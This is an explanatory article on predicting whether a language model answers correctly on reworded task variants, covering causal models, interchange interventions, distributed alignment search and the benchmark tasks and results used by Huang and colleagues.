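# Predicting a language model's behaviour on task variants with linear maps from activations to causal variables

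## The prediction problem and the concepts it uses

Developers usually measure large language models by counting right answers on a fixed set of examples. This count can mislead because the same model often gets fewer answers right when a task is reworded, contains a few typos or gives prices in another currency, even though the rule that determines the right answer has not changed. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a neural network, suggests a way to anticipate such failures. Researchers first work out how the network solves the task in its familiar form, then look inside the network to check whether it performs the same computation on an altered input.

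Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this idea on five tasks, with two altered forms of each. They worked mostly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta that is small by 2026 standards. The PriceTag task asks whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The model got 96% of answers right with the original wording, 91% with a different currency symbol and 80% with typos. Another task asks which of two people in a short story receives an object, and rephrasing the prompt lowered accuracy from 98% to 71%. Huang and colleagues chose alterations that lowered accuracy noticeably, which ensured that there were errors to predict but probably makes these drops overstate how fragile the model is in general.

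Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution, which normally means "unlike the training data". Outsiders can rarely inspect a language model's training data, so Huang and colleagues define the shift relative to the task. A task variant changes the wording, language, symbols, names or distractors, but the right answer still follows from the same rule. A model should handle all of these changes if it has a systematic solution, but may not if it relies on some quirk of the original prompt.

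### Three things one might predict

Predicting what the model will do can mean predicting its answer, whether that answer is correct, or which of several rules it follows.

Predicting the answer means naming the word the model will output. Interpretability researchers do this often, but mostly to forecast the effect of changing something inside a network. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that researchers rarely forecast outputs on inputs that are new to the model.

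Huang and colleagues predict whether a model's answer is correct, so that someone can decide whether to trust an answer nobody has checked. On a yes/no task, this is close to predicting the answer itself, because anyone who knows the right answer and whether the model got it right also knows what the model said. Predicting correctness is mainly useful when the right answer is unknown. Huang and colleagues assume a set of original-form inputs on which the model's answers have been marked correct or incorrect (the verified set), but no such labels for the variants. They grade each predictor by its AUC-ROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1.

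The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) announces a competition on a closely related problem with much harder material. Entrants receive an olympiad mathematics problem, a model that solves it and a type of alteration, and must predict whether the model will still solve the altered versions. The organisers' first baseline, a classifier that uses the model's activations, was right 58% of the time. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it reasons was right 69% of the time, and guessing would be right 50% of the time. The organisers report margins of 7.5 and 10 points, so the first baseline is hard to distinguish from guessing.

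Rule prediction matters when several rules fit all the model's observed behaviour. Li and colleagues trained 270 small networks to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit every training string: accept if there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or accept if the brackets nest properly. All the networks reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training, so this accuracy did not show which rule each network followed. The string ")(" can show this, because the first rule accepts it and the second rejects it. If we know which rule a network follows, we can predict its answers to all such strings.

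### Activations, layers and subspaces

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Its layers then revise these lists in sequence. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, and its layer and token position are its site. In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) devised the PriceTag task for Alpaca, a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. An 80-token prompt therefore gives Alpaca 2,560 sites.

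No layer starts afresh. Each one adds its output to what it received, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in their survey of the field:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the activations after layer $\ell$. The attention part, $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$, mainly moves information between token positions. $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ transforms each position separately, starting from $h'_\ell$, the running total after attention's output is added. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Huang and colleagues take all their internal measurements from it because everything one layer passes to the next goes through it.

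Suppose the network works out that the price is below the upper bound. Researchers look for that fact in a direction rather than in a single neuron (one of the 4,096 numbers), because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. A direction is a fixed set of weights for combining the numbers, and it can draw on all of them at once. One or more directions together span a subspace. For example, one direction spans a line and two span a plane. Projecting an activation onto a subspace keeps the part that lies within it and discards the rest. The two parts add up to the original activation, so a researcher can alter one without changing the other.

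A two-neuron network from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, shows why directions matter. It takes two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 for false or 1 for true, and has to output "true" only when both are 1. Its neurons hold

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2,$$

and it outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. Neither neuron holds $x_1$ by itself. The combination $0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2$ does, apart from rounding. So the network keeps its first input intact, in a direction that lies 20 degrees away from the first neuron's own axis.

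### Causal models and interventions

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each variable that computes its value from the others. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value. Variables downstream of it still get their values from their own mechanisms.

The inputs for PriceTag are a lower bound, an upper bound and a price. The causal variables are two intermediate true/false values, "above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound", and the output is yes when both are true. With bounds of 3 and 8 and a price of 5, both are true and the answer is yes. With a price of 9, "above the lower bound" is still true but "below the upper bound" is false, so the answer is no.

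Suppose we run the causal model on the price-5 input but give "below the upper bound" the value it has on the price-9 input. The model then combines one true value and one false value, so its answer changes from yes to no, although the prompt still gives a price of 5. This operation is called an interchange intervention. The price-5 input, which we run, is the base input, and the price-9 input, which supplies the value, is the source input. The causal model's answer after the swap is the counterfactual label, which we can work out by hand before running the network.

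The same operation on the network takes two runs. The researcher first runs the network on the source input and records the activation at a chosen site. The researcher then runs it on the base input, replaces the part of the activation that lies in the variable's subspace with the same part of the source activation, and computes the later layers from the result. Everything outside the subspace, which Huang and colleagues call the background variables, keeps its base value. If the network computes the answer as the causal model describes, and the subspace is correct, its answer should change from yes to no.

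Other swaps test other things. With the bounds still at 3 and 8:

| Base price | Source price | Variable copied | Answer before | Counterfactual label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9 | below the upper bound | yes | no |
| 5 | 9 | above the lower bound | yes | yes |
| 5 | 2 | above the lower bound | yes | no |
| 9 | 2 | below the upper bound | no | yes |

In the second row the answer should not change, because both prices exceed 3. If the network switches to no, the copied subspace carries more than its variable, perhaps the finished answer. The last row is a stricter test because both prices give no when run normally, and only combining one check from each run gives yes. A subspace that held only the finished answer would therefore fail. A network can also fail this row because it works differently from the causal model. Huang and colleagues saw signs that Llama answers no as soon as a price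 fails the lower-bound check, without making the upper-bound check. If so, the price-2 run has no upper-bound result to copy.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the counterfactual label. Researchers estimate it over many random pairs of inputs. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and IIA equals ordinary accuracy. An IIA score is hard to interpret without a baseline. For the two-check model of PriceTag, Wu and colleagues measured an IIA of up to 0.86 in Alpaca, compared with about 0.50 for subspaces chosen at random. Alpaca's accuracy on the task was 0.85.

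A correct causal model can still get a low score if the variable is copied along the wrong direction. In the two-neuron network, take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and copy the variable "the first input is true". Both inputs should now count as true, so the counterfactual label is "true". Copying the first neuron makes the total 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, below the threshold of 1.8, and the network outputs "false". Copying the component along the rotated direction makes it 0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88, and the network outputs "true". A researcher who tried only single neurons would have wrongly rejected the causal model. To avoid this mistake, Geiger and colleagues devised distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds suitable directions by gradient descent. The function that DAS learns, from activations at a site to a causal variable, is an alignment map.

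### Decodable information and used information

An easier way to look for a variable is to collect activations, label each with the variable's value, and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the value from the activation. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the variable, but the network may not use it.

Barez and colleagues list several reasons why a probe may appear to decode a variable that the model does not use. The information may be left over from an earlier step and unused by later layers, or the probe may have found something that only correlates with the variable. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives a grammatical example of the second problem, in which a probe that seems to detect nouns and verbs may be recognising particular words that belong to those categories. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues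 built a simple network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output.

An interchange intervention can separate the cases. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a network that adds three numbers, where the hypothesis is that some location holds the sum of the first two. The network runs on (1, 2, 3), but with that location's activation copied from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis holds, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. The activation might also correlate with the third number, so a probe might be able to read that number from it. But an output of 12 shows that copying the activation did not replace the 3 with the 6, which would have given 15.

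Huang and colleagues argue that this distinction determines which measurements still work when a prompt's wording changes. A feature that merely accompanies right answers on the original prompt can stop doing so on a new one, while a feature that helps produce those answers is more likely to keep indicating them. They conclude that only features the model uses can reliably signal its behaviour. The bracket networks are evidence against so strong a claim. Li and colleagues could predict a network's rule from its attention patterns (how much weight it gives each bracket when it classifies the string), yet when they disabled the parts responsible, some turned out to have been working against the rule they predicted. A measurement may be more dependable across variants if the model uses the feature being measured, but prediction evidently doesn't require this.

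According to *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), interventions support claims about the effect of an edit over a set of prompts, but claims about what would have happened on one particular prompt remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. IIA is an average over many pairs, while a correctness predictor is applied to one input at a time, often from a task variant that the average didn't include. A high IIA on the original task therefore doesn't establish how accurate the predictions will be.

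### Where the method comes from

The underlying theory, causal abstraction, is older than its use on language models. Rubenstein and colleagues (2017) and Beckers and Halpern (2019) worked out when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a more detailed one. Scientists have applied such ideas to weather patterns, brains and epidemics. Neural networks suit these ideas unusually well because a researcher can read and set every number inside one.

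In 2021 Geiger and colleagues turned the theory into a procedure for networks, in which researchers write down a causal model, search for activations that match its variables, and check the match with interchange interventions. They tested it on a hard set of logical inferences between sentences. A network based on the language model BERT got 88% right and partly matched the causal structure of the logic behind the test, while a simpler network got 46% and showed no such structure. A follow-up, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), used the same kind of intervention to train networks towards a chosen causal model. DAS came in 2023, and in the same year Wu and colleagues scaled it up to Alpaca, which has seven billion parameters. Geiger and colleagues submitted their journal paper on the general theory in January 2023 and published it in May 2025. By then it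 also described activation patching, sparse autoencoders, steering and several other interpretability methods in terms of causal abstraction.

All of that work aimed to explain behaviour that researchers had already observed. Huang and colleagues used the explanations to predict whether the model would answer correctly. Their strongest method copies a test input's causal variables into verified inputs and checks that the expected answers follow. It did best on eight of the ten task variants and raised average AUC-ROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

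## Writing down the causal model and the task variants

Before fitting a map from activations to a causal variable, a researcher has to specify the input variables, the intermediate variables and the rule that gives the output. The researcher also needs a prompt that presents the inputs to the network and a way to extract an answer from the text the network generates. These choices affect every later score because they determine which swaps count as successes and which answers count as errors.

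Huang and colleagues define a task as a function from input variables to an output. For PriceTag, with lower bound $x_{lb}$, upper bound $x_{ub}$ and price $x_q$, the function is

$$f(x_{lb}, x_{ub}, x_q) = (x_{lb} < x_q) \wedge (x_q < x_{ub}),$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". When the task is to recall facts, the function is just a look-up table. A template then turns the inputs into text. The PriceTag template asks whether an item costs between two dollar amounts and then gives its price. The numbers run from 0 to 20, and the price never equals a bound, so it doesn't matter whether "between" includes the bounds. Everything else in the template, such as the dollar sign, is background that should not affect the answer.

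The function determines the right answers, and the causal model adds a claim about the steps the network takes to reach them. Many different sets of steps can compute the same function. Wu and colleagues wrote four causal models for PriceTag, all of which always give the right answer. The first checks the price against the lower bound in a separate step and against the upper bound in the output step. The second makes both checks in separate steps. The third finds the midpoint between the bounds and compares the price's distance from it with half the width of the interval. With bounds of 3 and 8 and a price of 5, the midpoint is 5.5, the distance is 0.5 and half the width is 2.5, so the answer is yes. The fourth passes the whole interval to the output step.

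Interchange interventions on Alpaca distinguished these models, which correct answers alone could not do. The one-check model reached an IIA of 0.90, slightly above the two-check model's 0.86. The midpoint and whole-interval models reached only 0.70 and 0.72, even though random subspaces score higher for them (about 0.60) than for the other two. The one-check model is a coarser version of the two-check model, so both can be correct descriptions of the same network.

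### The five causal models

Huang and colleagues took their causal models from earlier interpretability research.

| Task | What the prompt asks for | Intermediate variable | Output rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI (indirect object identification) | The name that appears only once in a sentence | Position of that name, first or second | Give the name at that position |
| PriceTag | Whether a price lies between two bounds | "Above the lower bound" and "below the upper bound" | Yes if both are true |
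| RAVEL | The country of a city | The country | Give the country's name |
| MMLU | The right option in a multiple-choice question | Position of the right option | Give the label at that position |
| UnlearnHP | The book a passage comes from, after an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter | Whether to refuse | Refuse or name the book |

In IOI, the prompt might say that Mary and John were working at a shop and that John decided to give a book to someone. The causal model computes the position of the name that appears only once, which is "first", and outputs "Mary". In a source input where Anna and Paul were working and Anna gives the book, the position is "second". If we copy that position into the first prompt, the answer should become "John". A subspace that carried the name itself would give "Paul" instead, so this swap tests whether the network stores a position.

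The IOI and PriceTag models are full algorithms that a person could follow to work out every right answer. The other three describe only part of the computation. RAVEL's model maps a city to its country without explaining how the network recalls the fact. The task comes from *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others, for example by giving Paris Tokyo's continent while its language stays French. The prediction study uses only the country attribute, for 3,125 cities in 158 countries.

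The causal model for MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, describes only how a network goes from the position of its chosen option to a printed label. It omits the algebra or law needed to choose that option. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, isolates the step from position to label with questions that state that a box is brown and then ask for its colour. A position variable describes most of what a network must do to answer those questions, but only the last step of answering an MMLU question.

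In UnlearnHP, the instructions tell the model not to answer questions about Harry Potter and to pretend it doesn't know the characters or places. A user then supplies a passage and asks which book it is from. The right response is to withhold the answer. The causal model has a variable for whether Harry Potter occurs in the input and another for whether to refuse. Huang and colleagues use only the refusal variable for prediction.

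*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applied the same methods to language models that judge whether a program is correct. Its causal model is even smaller, with one intermediate variable, a yes/no verdict that determines the output. This model is easy to write because it would suit almost any yes/no question, but for the same reason it contains no hypothesis about how the network judges code.

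### Reading answers out of free text

Wu and colleagues told Alpaca to say yes or no, so its answer was a single token. The PriceTag prompt in the prediction study only asks a question, and Llama may reason for several sentences before answering. Huang and colleagues use pattern-matching rules to find a "yes" or "no" in the first 98 tokens, and discard the answer if those tokens contain no decision or support both answers. They chose 98 because that length gave the best AUC-ROC on development examples, so a setting tuned for prediction also helps determine which answers stay in the data.

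For IOI and RAVEL, they read only as many tokens as the longest correct answer needs. If the model completes an IOI sentence with "dog" or "school" instead of a name, they exclude the output as invalid rather than counting it as wrong. In RAVEL, they exclude replies such as "not a valid city", and they manually removed cities whose country is disputed.

UnlearnHP needs a different check because a good refusal has no fixed wording. The researchers search each answer for the author's name or the titles of the books, and verify every apparent failure by hand. They keep only passages that the model can identify, since failing to identify a passage could otherwise count as a refusal. An answer that revealed the book without using the author's name or a title could still count as a success.

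Accuracy on the prompts had to be high, so that there was a systematic solution to find, but below 100%, to leave errors to study. Invalid outputs also had to stay under 10%. Explicit instructions help raise accuracy and reduce invalid outputs. Mueller and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 8B an IOI sentence to complete with no instructions, and it was right 71% of the time. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% on a prompt that begins by asking for the non-repeated name. The comparison is rough because these are different versions of Llama.

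Campos and colleagues avoided most of these parsing problems by requiring a one-token verdict and running each program's tests to check whether the verdict was right. However, answering immediately lowered the accuracy of one of their two models, gpt-oss-20b, which normally reasons before it answers.

### The verified set and the counterfactual pairs

For each task except UnlearnHP, Huang and colleagues drew three samples, each with 2,048 examples for training, 1,024 for validation and 1,024 for testing. UnlearnHP has half as many examples because the books had too few sentences. In every split, the model answered half the examples correctly. Errors are rare on the easier tasks. At IOI's 2% error rate, collecting the 2,048 wrong answers for one sample would take about 100,000 prompts. The released data are therefore large, with 142,805 prompts and labels for two models, according to AIMS's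 *OOD-Prediction*, a Stanford catalogue page.

The pairs that train the map include only examples the language model answered correctly. A set of 1,024 such examples gives about a million possible base-source pairs. The researchers drew 10,000 of these at random and used the causal model to work out the counterfactual label for each.

They leave out wrong answers because each label is right only if the network computed what the causal model specifies. Suppose the bounds are 3 and 8, the price is 9, and the network wrongly answers yes. It may have stored "below the upper bound" as true. Copying that value into another input would then fail to change the answer to no, even if the subspace were right. RAVEL filters its data in the same way, partly so that differences in how methods handle errors don't distort the comparison. The resulting map describes how the network works when it answers correctly.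 The predictors need this to check whether the network processes a new input the same way.

The choice of pairs matters too. Mueller and colleagues point out that if a researcher makes the second IOI input by replacing a name with a random one, the network's task becomes preferring the right name to a random name, rather than producing the right name. Their benchmark therefore fixes the counterfactual inputs for each example, such as the same question with its options in another order. Random pairs are simpler to make but vary in how much they test. If the two IOI positions are equally common, half of all random pairs have the same position in both inputs. The answer should stay the same for these pairs, so they test only whether the swap does damage. In RAVEL, which has 158 countries, the answer should change for most random pairs.

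### Ten variants

Huang and colleagues define the shift relative to the task partly because they lack access to the training data. They also argue that, even with the data, it would be hard to measure how unusual a prompt is without knowing which of its features the model uses. They still relied on an assumption about the training data when they chose the original prompts, which they filled with values they assumed were frequent there, such as common American names.

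| Task | Change | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PriceTag | Lira signs replace dollar signs | 96 → 91 |
| PriceTag | Typos and stray punctuation | 96 → 80 |
| IOI | Chinese names replace American ones | 98 → 83 |
| IOI | A question about a story replaces the instruction | 98 → 71 |
| RAVEL | Japanese field labels replace English ones | 90 → 86 |
| RAVEL | Two example cities from one country precede the question | 90 → 78 |
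| MMLU | "Alfa, Bravo, Charlie, Delta" replace "A, B, C, D" | 65 → 60 |
| MMLU | A fifth option states that the correct answer is A | 65 → 55 |
| UnlearnHP | Passages of 128 words replace passages of 10 to 64 | 97 → 96 |
| UnlearnHP | The question is reworded | 97 → 92 |

The MMLU label change illustrates the idea most clearly. On a poster about the study, Huang and colleagues show a question about the degree of a field extension, with the options 0, 4, 2 and 6. The model correctly answers B when the options have the usual letters, but wrongly answers "Delta" when they have the new labels, even though the mathematics and the order of the options are the same. For the variant with a fifth option, the researchers removed every question whose right answer was A, because otherwise two options would have been correct.

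In the RAVEL variant with two examples, both example cities are in the same country, such as Suriname, and the city the model is asked about is in another country. A model could match both examples by always answering "Suriname", although the field label "country" makes the intended task clear. The UnlearnHP rewording tells the model to start its answer with "Book:", which encourages it to name a book when it should refuse.

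Several variants change more than their names suggest. The original IOI prompt ends with an unfinished sentence, while the version with Chinese names ends with "Answer:", which may explain part of the 15-point drop. The PriceTag version with typos also adds "Answer:", and it replaces "between" with "b/t" and "and" with "&&". Such extra changes matter little for testing a predictor, which has to cope with whatever changed, but they make it harder to tell what caused the errors.

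It is harder to tell whether the rule stays the same in the story version of IOI. The original task is to give the name that isn't repeated, while the new one is to say which of two characters is likely to receive the object. The right answer is the same, but a model could infer it from the story without checking which name occurs twice. Huang and colleagues say that they keep the instructions explicit and don't change the essential mechanism for solving the task, but they can guarantee only that inputs and answers still correspond in the same way. If a model switched to another valid method, it would look as if it had abandoned its solution.

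The AIMO competition has a stricter way to keep the rule fixed. Mathematicians replace the numbers in an olympiad problem with slots, state which values are allowed, and write a program that computes the answer for any of them. In one geometry problem, the slots are the sides of a triangle, and one side must be more than twice as long as another. The program gives the right answer for every altered version, but only for changes the template can express.

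### How selection can bias the results

Huang and colleagues break down the RAVEL variant by country, which shows how much it can matter that they kept only variants that lowered accuracy. When both example cities were in Vietnam, accuracy fell by only one point, from 90% to 89%. It fell to 85% with India, 78% with Panama and 72% with Suriname. (The main results give 78% for this variant, but the prediction scores beside that figure are the ones for Suriname, so the true drop is probably 18 points.)

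The choice of country also changes how the predictors compare. With Vietnam, the model's confidence in its own output predicted correctness as well as counterfactual simulation did, with an AUC-ROC of 0.93 for both. With Suriname, the AUC-ROC of the best confidence score fell to 0.74, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.93. Selecting harmful variants therefore favours methods that still predict well under large shifts. That is reasonable if large shifts are the main concern, but we can't use the average advantage across the ten variants to predict the advantage under a mild rewording.

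Campos and colleagues fitted predictors on programs in one language and tested them on another, using Python, C++ and Java. They did not choose their shifts for how much they hurt performance. Qwen3-Coder-30B judged C++ and Java programs less accurately than Python programs. Gpt-oss-20b did worse on C++ than on Python but slightly better on Java, at 65% compared with 62% on Python (averaging its accuracy on correct and incorrect programs). The results for the causal methods were also more mixed. These methods had a clear advantage for one of the two models when the programming language changed, but they did not transfer reliably between sets of problems.

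Discarding invalid answers can introduce another bias. Even with a limit of 10%, the discarded answers could outnumber the errors, because the model gets only 4% of answers wrong on the longer UnlearnHP passages and 9% wrong on PriceTag with lira signs. Some of the discarded answers are also failures that a user would care about, such as a reply that argues for both yes and no. Removing them makes the labels more trustworthy, but the scores then apply only to answers that someone can clearly mark as right or wrong. Štefánik and colleagues accept a similar limitation in the AIMO competition by leaving out problems that the model doesn't solve consistently in their original form, as well as alterations with inconsistent effects. A warning may help most in such borderline cases.

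### Relying on a human-written hypothesis

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they could only test the causal models they thought of, so a failed search does not show that a network lacks causal structure. Borrowing a causal model from earlier work saves effort, but it may not fit a new network. Researchers first worked out the IOI mechanism in GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, and Mueller and colleagues warn that a network this small may work in a qualitatively different way from larger ones. A borrowed causal model therefore needs to be tested again in each new network.

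Huang and colleagues offer two replies. The first is that software could propose the hypotheses. Some interpretability tools already describe in plain language what a part of a network responds to. A researcher could turn such a description into a three-step causal model (input to concept to output), test it with interchange interventions, and use it for prediction. This remains a proposal, since all five causal models in the study came from earlier research. In related work, *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses behavioural programs to learn which vectors inside a network carry a concept.

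The second reply is that a partial model is enough. The multiple-choice format gives 57 MMLU subjects a shared structure, even though nobody can write down how a network answers questions on international law. The step in which a network puts an already formed answer into words is another structure that can be described with little knowledge of the task. The Suriname result supports this reply, because RAVEL's causal model is partial and counterfactual simulation still scored 0.93. MMLU gives weaker support. Huang and colleagues write that causal methods did not outperform confidence scores there, and they suggest that the very incomplete causal model is the reason. Counterfactual simulation did score slightly higher on the variant with a fifth option, however.

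They also argue that many real applications have structure that a causal model could use. Some benchmarks generate their questions from symbolic templates, and some systems write medical records with references to entries in a database. But a template describes how people built the input, and the network may process it differently. The AIMO program for the triangle problem reaches the answer in seven steps, and a language model could get the same answer through different steps. Such a program can suggest a causal model, but only interventions on the network can show whether the network follows it.

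## Fitting a linear map from activations to a causal variable

The variables in a causal model are explicit, so their values are easy to replace. To replace a variable's value in a network, a researcher needs to know which part of which activation carries it. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns this from examples. It starts with arbitrary directions and replaces the base input's activation along them with the source input's. It then compares the network's answer with the counterfactual label and adjusts the directions so that the two agree more often.

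Before DAS, researchers had to test groups of neurons one by one. An activation of 4,096 numbers contains 8.4 million pairs of neurons and far more larger groups. Even a complete search could fail, as in the two-neuron network whose variables lay along rotated directions. Geiger and colleagues avoided both problems by searching over directions instead. A computer can turn a direction a little at a time and check whether the match improves, which isn't possible with groups because each neuron is either in a group or not.

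### How DAS works

The researcher chooses a site and the number of dimensions, $k$, of a subspace of the activations there. The directions that span this subspace form the rows of a $k \times d$ matrix $Q$, where $d$ is the number of entries in an activation. The rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. Multiplying an activation $h$ by $Q$ gives $k$ coordinates, which serve as the network's version of the causal variable. Multiplying these coordinates by $Q^\top$ ($Q$ with its rows and columns exchanged) turns them back into a vector with $d$ entries. So $Q^\top Q h$ is the part of the activation inside the subspace, and $(I - Q^\top Q)h$ is the rest, where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.

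Training repeats the following steps over many pairs of inputs:

1. Run the network on the base input and on the source input, and record the activation at the chosen site each time.
2. Build a new activation from the background of the base and the subspace of the source:

$$h_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\,h_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\,h_{\text{source}}$$

3. Put $h_{\text{new}}$ in place of the base activation and let the network compute its remaining layers.
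4. Measure the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network now gives to the counterfactual label.
5. Change $Q$ slightly in whatever way most reduces the average cross-entropy.

The cross-entropy is 1.61 if the network gives the counterfactual label a probability of 0.2, and 0.11 if the probability is 0.9. DAS minimises cross-entropy instead of maximising IIA because IIA counts only whether the answer matches. A small change in $Q$ usually leaves IIA the same, but it always shifts the probabilities a little, so training can use the resulting change in cross-entropy to improve $Q$.

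The network's weights stay frozen, so training can't teach the network to follow the causal model. It can only look for a subspace in which swaps already have the effect that the causal model predicts. Swaps in such a subspace can sometimes produce the right response through a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.

### A worked example

Suppose that an activation has three numbers and the subspace has one dimension, with $Q = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. A positive coordinate means "the price is below the upper bound" and a negative one means that it isn't. The base activation is $(2, 1, 0)$ and the source activation is $(-1, -2, 4)$. Their coordinates are

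$$Q h_{\text{base}} = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 0 = 2.0,$$
$$Q h_{\text{source}} = 0.6 \times (-1) + 0.8 \times (-2) + 0 \times 4 = -2.2.$$

The part of the base activation inside the subspace is $2.0 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (1.2, 1.6, 0)$, which leaves a background of $(0.8, -0.6, 0)$. The part of the source activation inside the subspace is $-2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (-1.32, -1.76, 0)$. Adding this to the base's background gives

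$$h_{\text{new}} = (-0.52, -2.36, 0).$$

The coordinate of the new activation is $-2.2$, so the variable has changed from true to false. The third number is still 0, although it is 4 in the source, because $Q$ gives it no weight. The swap changed the first two numbers but preserved the information they hold besides the variable. The combination $0.8h_1 - 0.6h_2$, which is orthogonal to $Q$, is 1.0 before and after the swap, while in the source it is 0.4.

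If the base answer was yes, the counterfactual label is no. If the network still answers yes after the swap, the cross-entropy is high, and training rotates $Q$ to reduce it. If the network also stores part of the comparison in the third neuron, $Q$ will gain some weight on that neuron, and later swaps will copy that part too.

### What a perfect fit can mean

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on two problems for which they had networks that never made a mistake. In the first, the input is two pairs of items, and the network outputs "true" if both pairs match or neither does. DAS found subspaces for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an IIA of 100%. In the second, a language model predicts whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. The causal variable is the relation between the two words, such as every dog being a mammal, and IIA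 was again 100%.

However, the two subspaces held different kinds of information. The researchers could divide the subspace for the word relation into one part that identified the first word and another that identified the second. This subspace seems to have stored the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation, rather than the relation itself. The researchers could not divide the subspaces for matching items in this way, so in that network the result of the comparison had replaced the items. Even a perfect IIA does not show whether a subspace holds a computed result or only the inputs needed to compute it.

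A network that has stored both words correctly can still get the relation between them wrong in a later layer, so finding both words in the activations is weaker evidence that the network will answer correctly than finding the correct relation.

### Choosing the layer, token and dimension

DAS finds the best subspace at a given site, but the researcher still has to choose the site. The structure of a language model rules out many sites. The model processes text from left to right, so the activation at a token can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In PriceTag, the bounds come before the price, so the activations at the bounds' tokens cannot depend on the comparison. A site's layer can also be too early, before the network has computed the variable, or too late, after the network has finished using it.

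Huang and colleagues settled on these sites in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers:

| Task | Variable | Layers | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Position of the name that appears once | 9–12 | End of the repeated name's second occurrence |
| PriceTag | Above the lower bound | 8–10 | Whole-number part of the price |
| PriceTag | Below the upper bound | 11–12 | Whole-number part of the price |
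| RAVEL | Country | 13–14 | End of the city's name |
| MMLU | Position of the right option | 17 | End of the prompt |
| UnlearnHP | Whether to refuse | 18 | End of the prompt |

Most of these sites are where one would expect the network to first have the information it needs. In IOI, for example, the network can't identify the repeated name until that name's second occurrence. The lower-bound check comes a few layers before the upper-bound check, which fits the evidence that Llama doesn't check the upper bound once a price has failed the lower one.

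A subspace with too few dimensions may miss part of the variable, but with too many, each swap also brings over unrelated information from the source, and in the extreme case replaces the whole activation. Huang and colleagues used 256 dimensions for IOI and far fewer for other tasks. The IOI variable has only two values, so a single direction could be enough. The network may need more because it spreads the position over many directions, or the larger subspace may carry other information that does little harm in this task.

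The researchers tried powers of two for the dimension and a range of layers and tokens, then kept the combination with the best AUC-ROC on validation examples in the original form of the task. They didn't use the task variants to make this choice. But they did tune the maps to predict correctness as well as to reproduce the causal model's behaviour, so the chosen sites don't necessarily have the highest IIA.

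Fitting one map takes little compute. Huang and colleagues went through their 10,000 training pairs only once. Most of the compute goes into repeating the fit for every candidate site. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* needed 1,188 training runs to test one new method on a standard set of tasks, because it covered every layer of each model at two or three token positions. In multiple-choice questions, the best token position changed from the label of the right option in early layers to the last token of the prompt in late layers. HyperDAS reduces this search by training a second network to choose the token position.

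### Learning the dimension: Boundless DAS

Plain DAS requires training a new map for each number of dimensions compared, so an activation of 1,024 values could require 1,024 runs at every site. Wu and colleagues created Boundless DAS to learn the number of dimensions and the directions together.

Boundless DAS learns a full set of $d$ orthonormal directions, which re-express the whole activation in new coordinates. It also learns a boundary, $b$, between the coordinates to copy and those to leave alone. A boundary that could only jump from one whole number to the next would be hard to train, so the method makes it gradual. Leaving aside the lower end of the block, coordinate $i$ gets the weight

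$$m_i = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{b - i}{\beta}\right),$$

where the sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The new value of the coordinate is a mixture, with a share $m_i$ from the source and $1 - m_i$ from the base. The temperature $\beta$ controls how sharp the boundary is. With $b = 10$ and $\beta = 2$, coordinate 8 has a weight of 0.73 and coordinate 12 a weight of 0.27. If $\beta$ falls to 0.1, the weights are practically 1 and 0.

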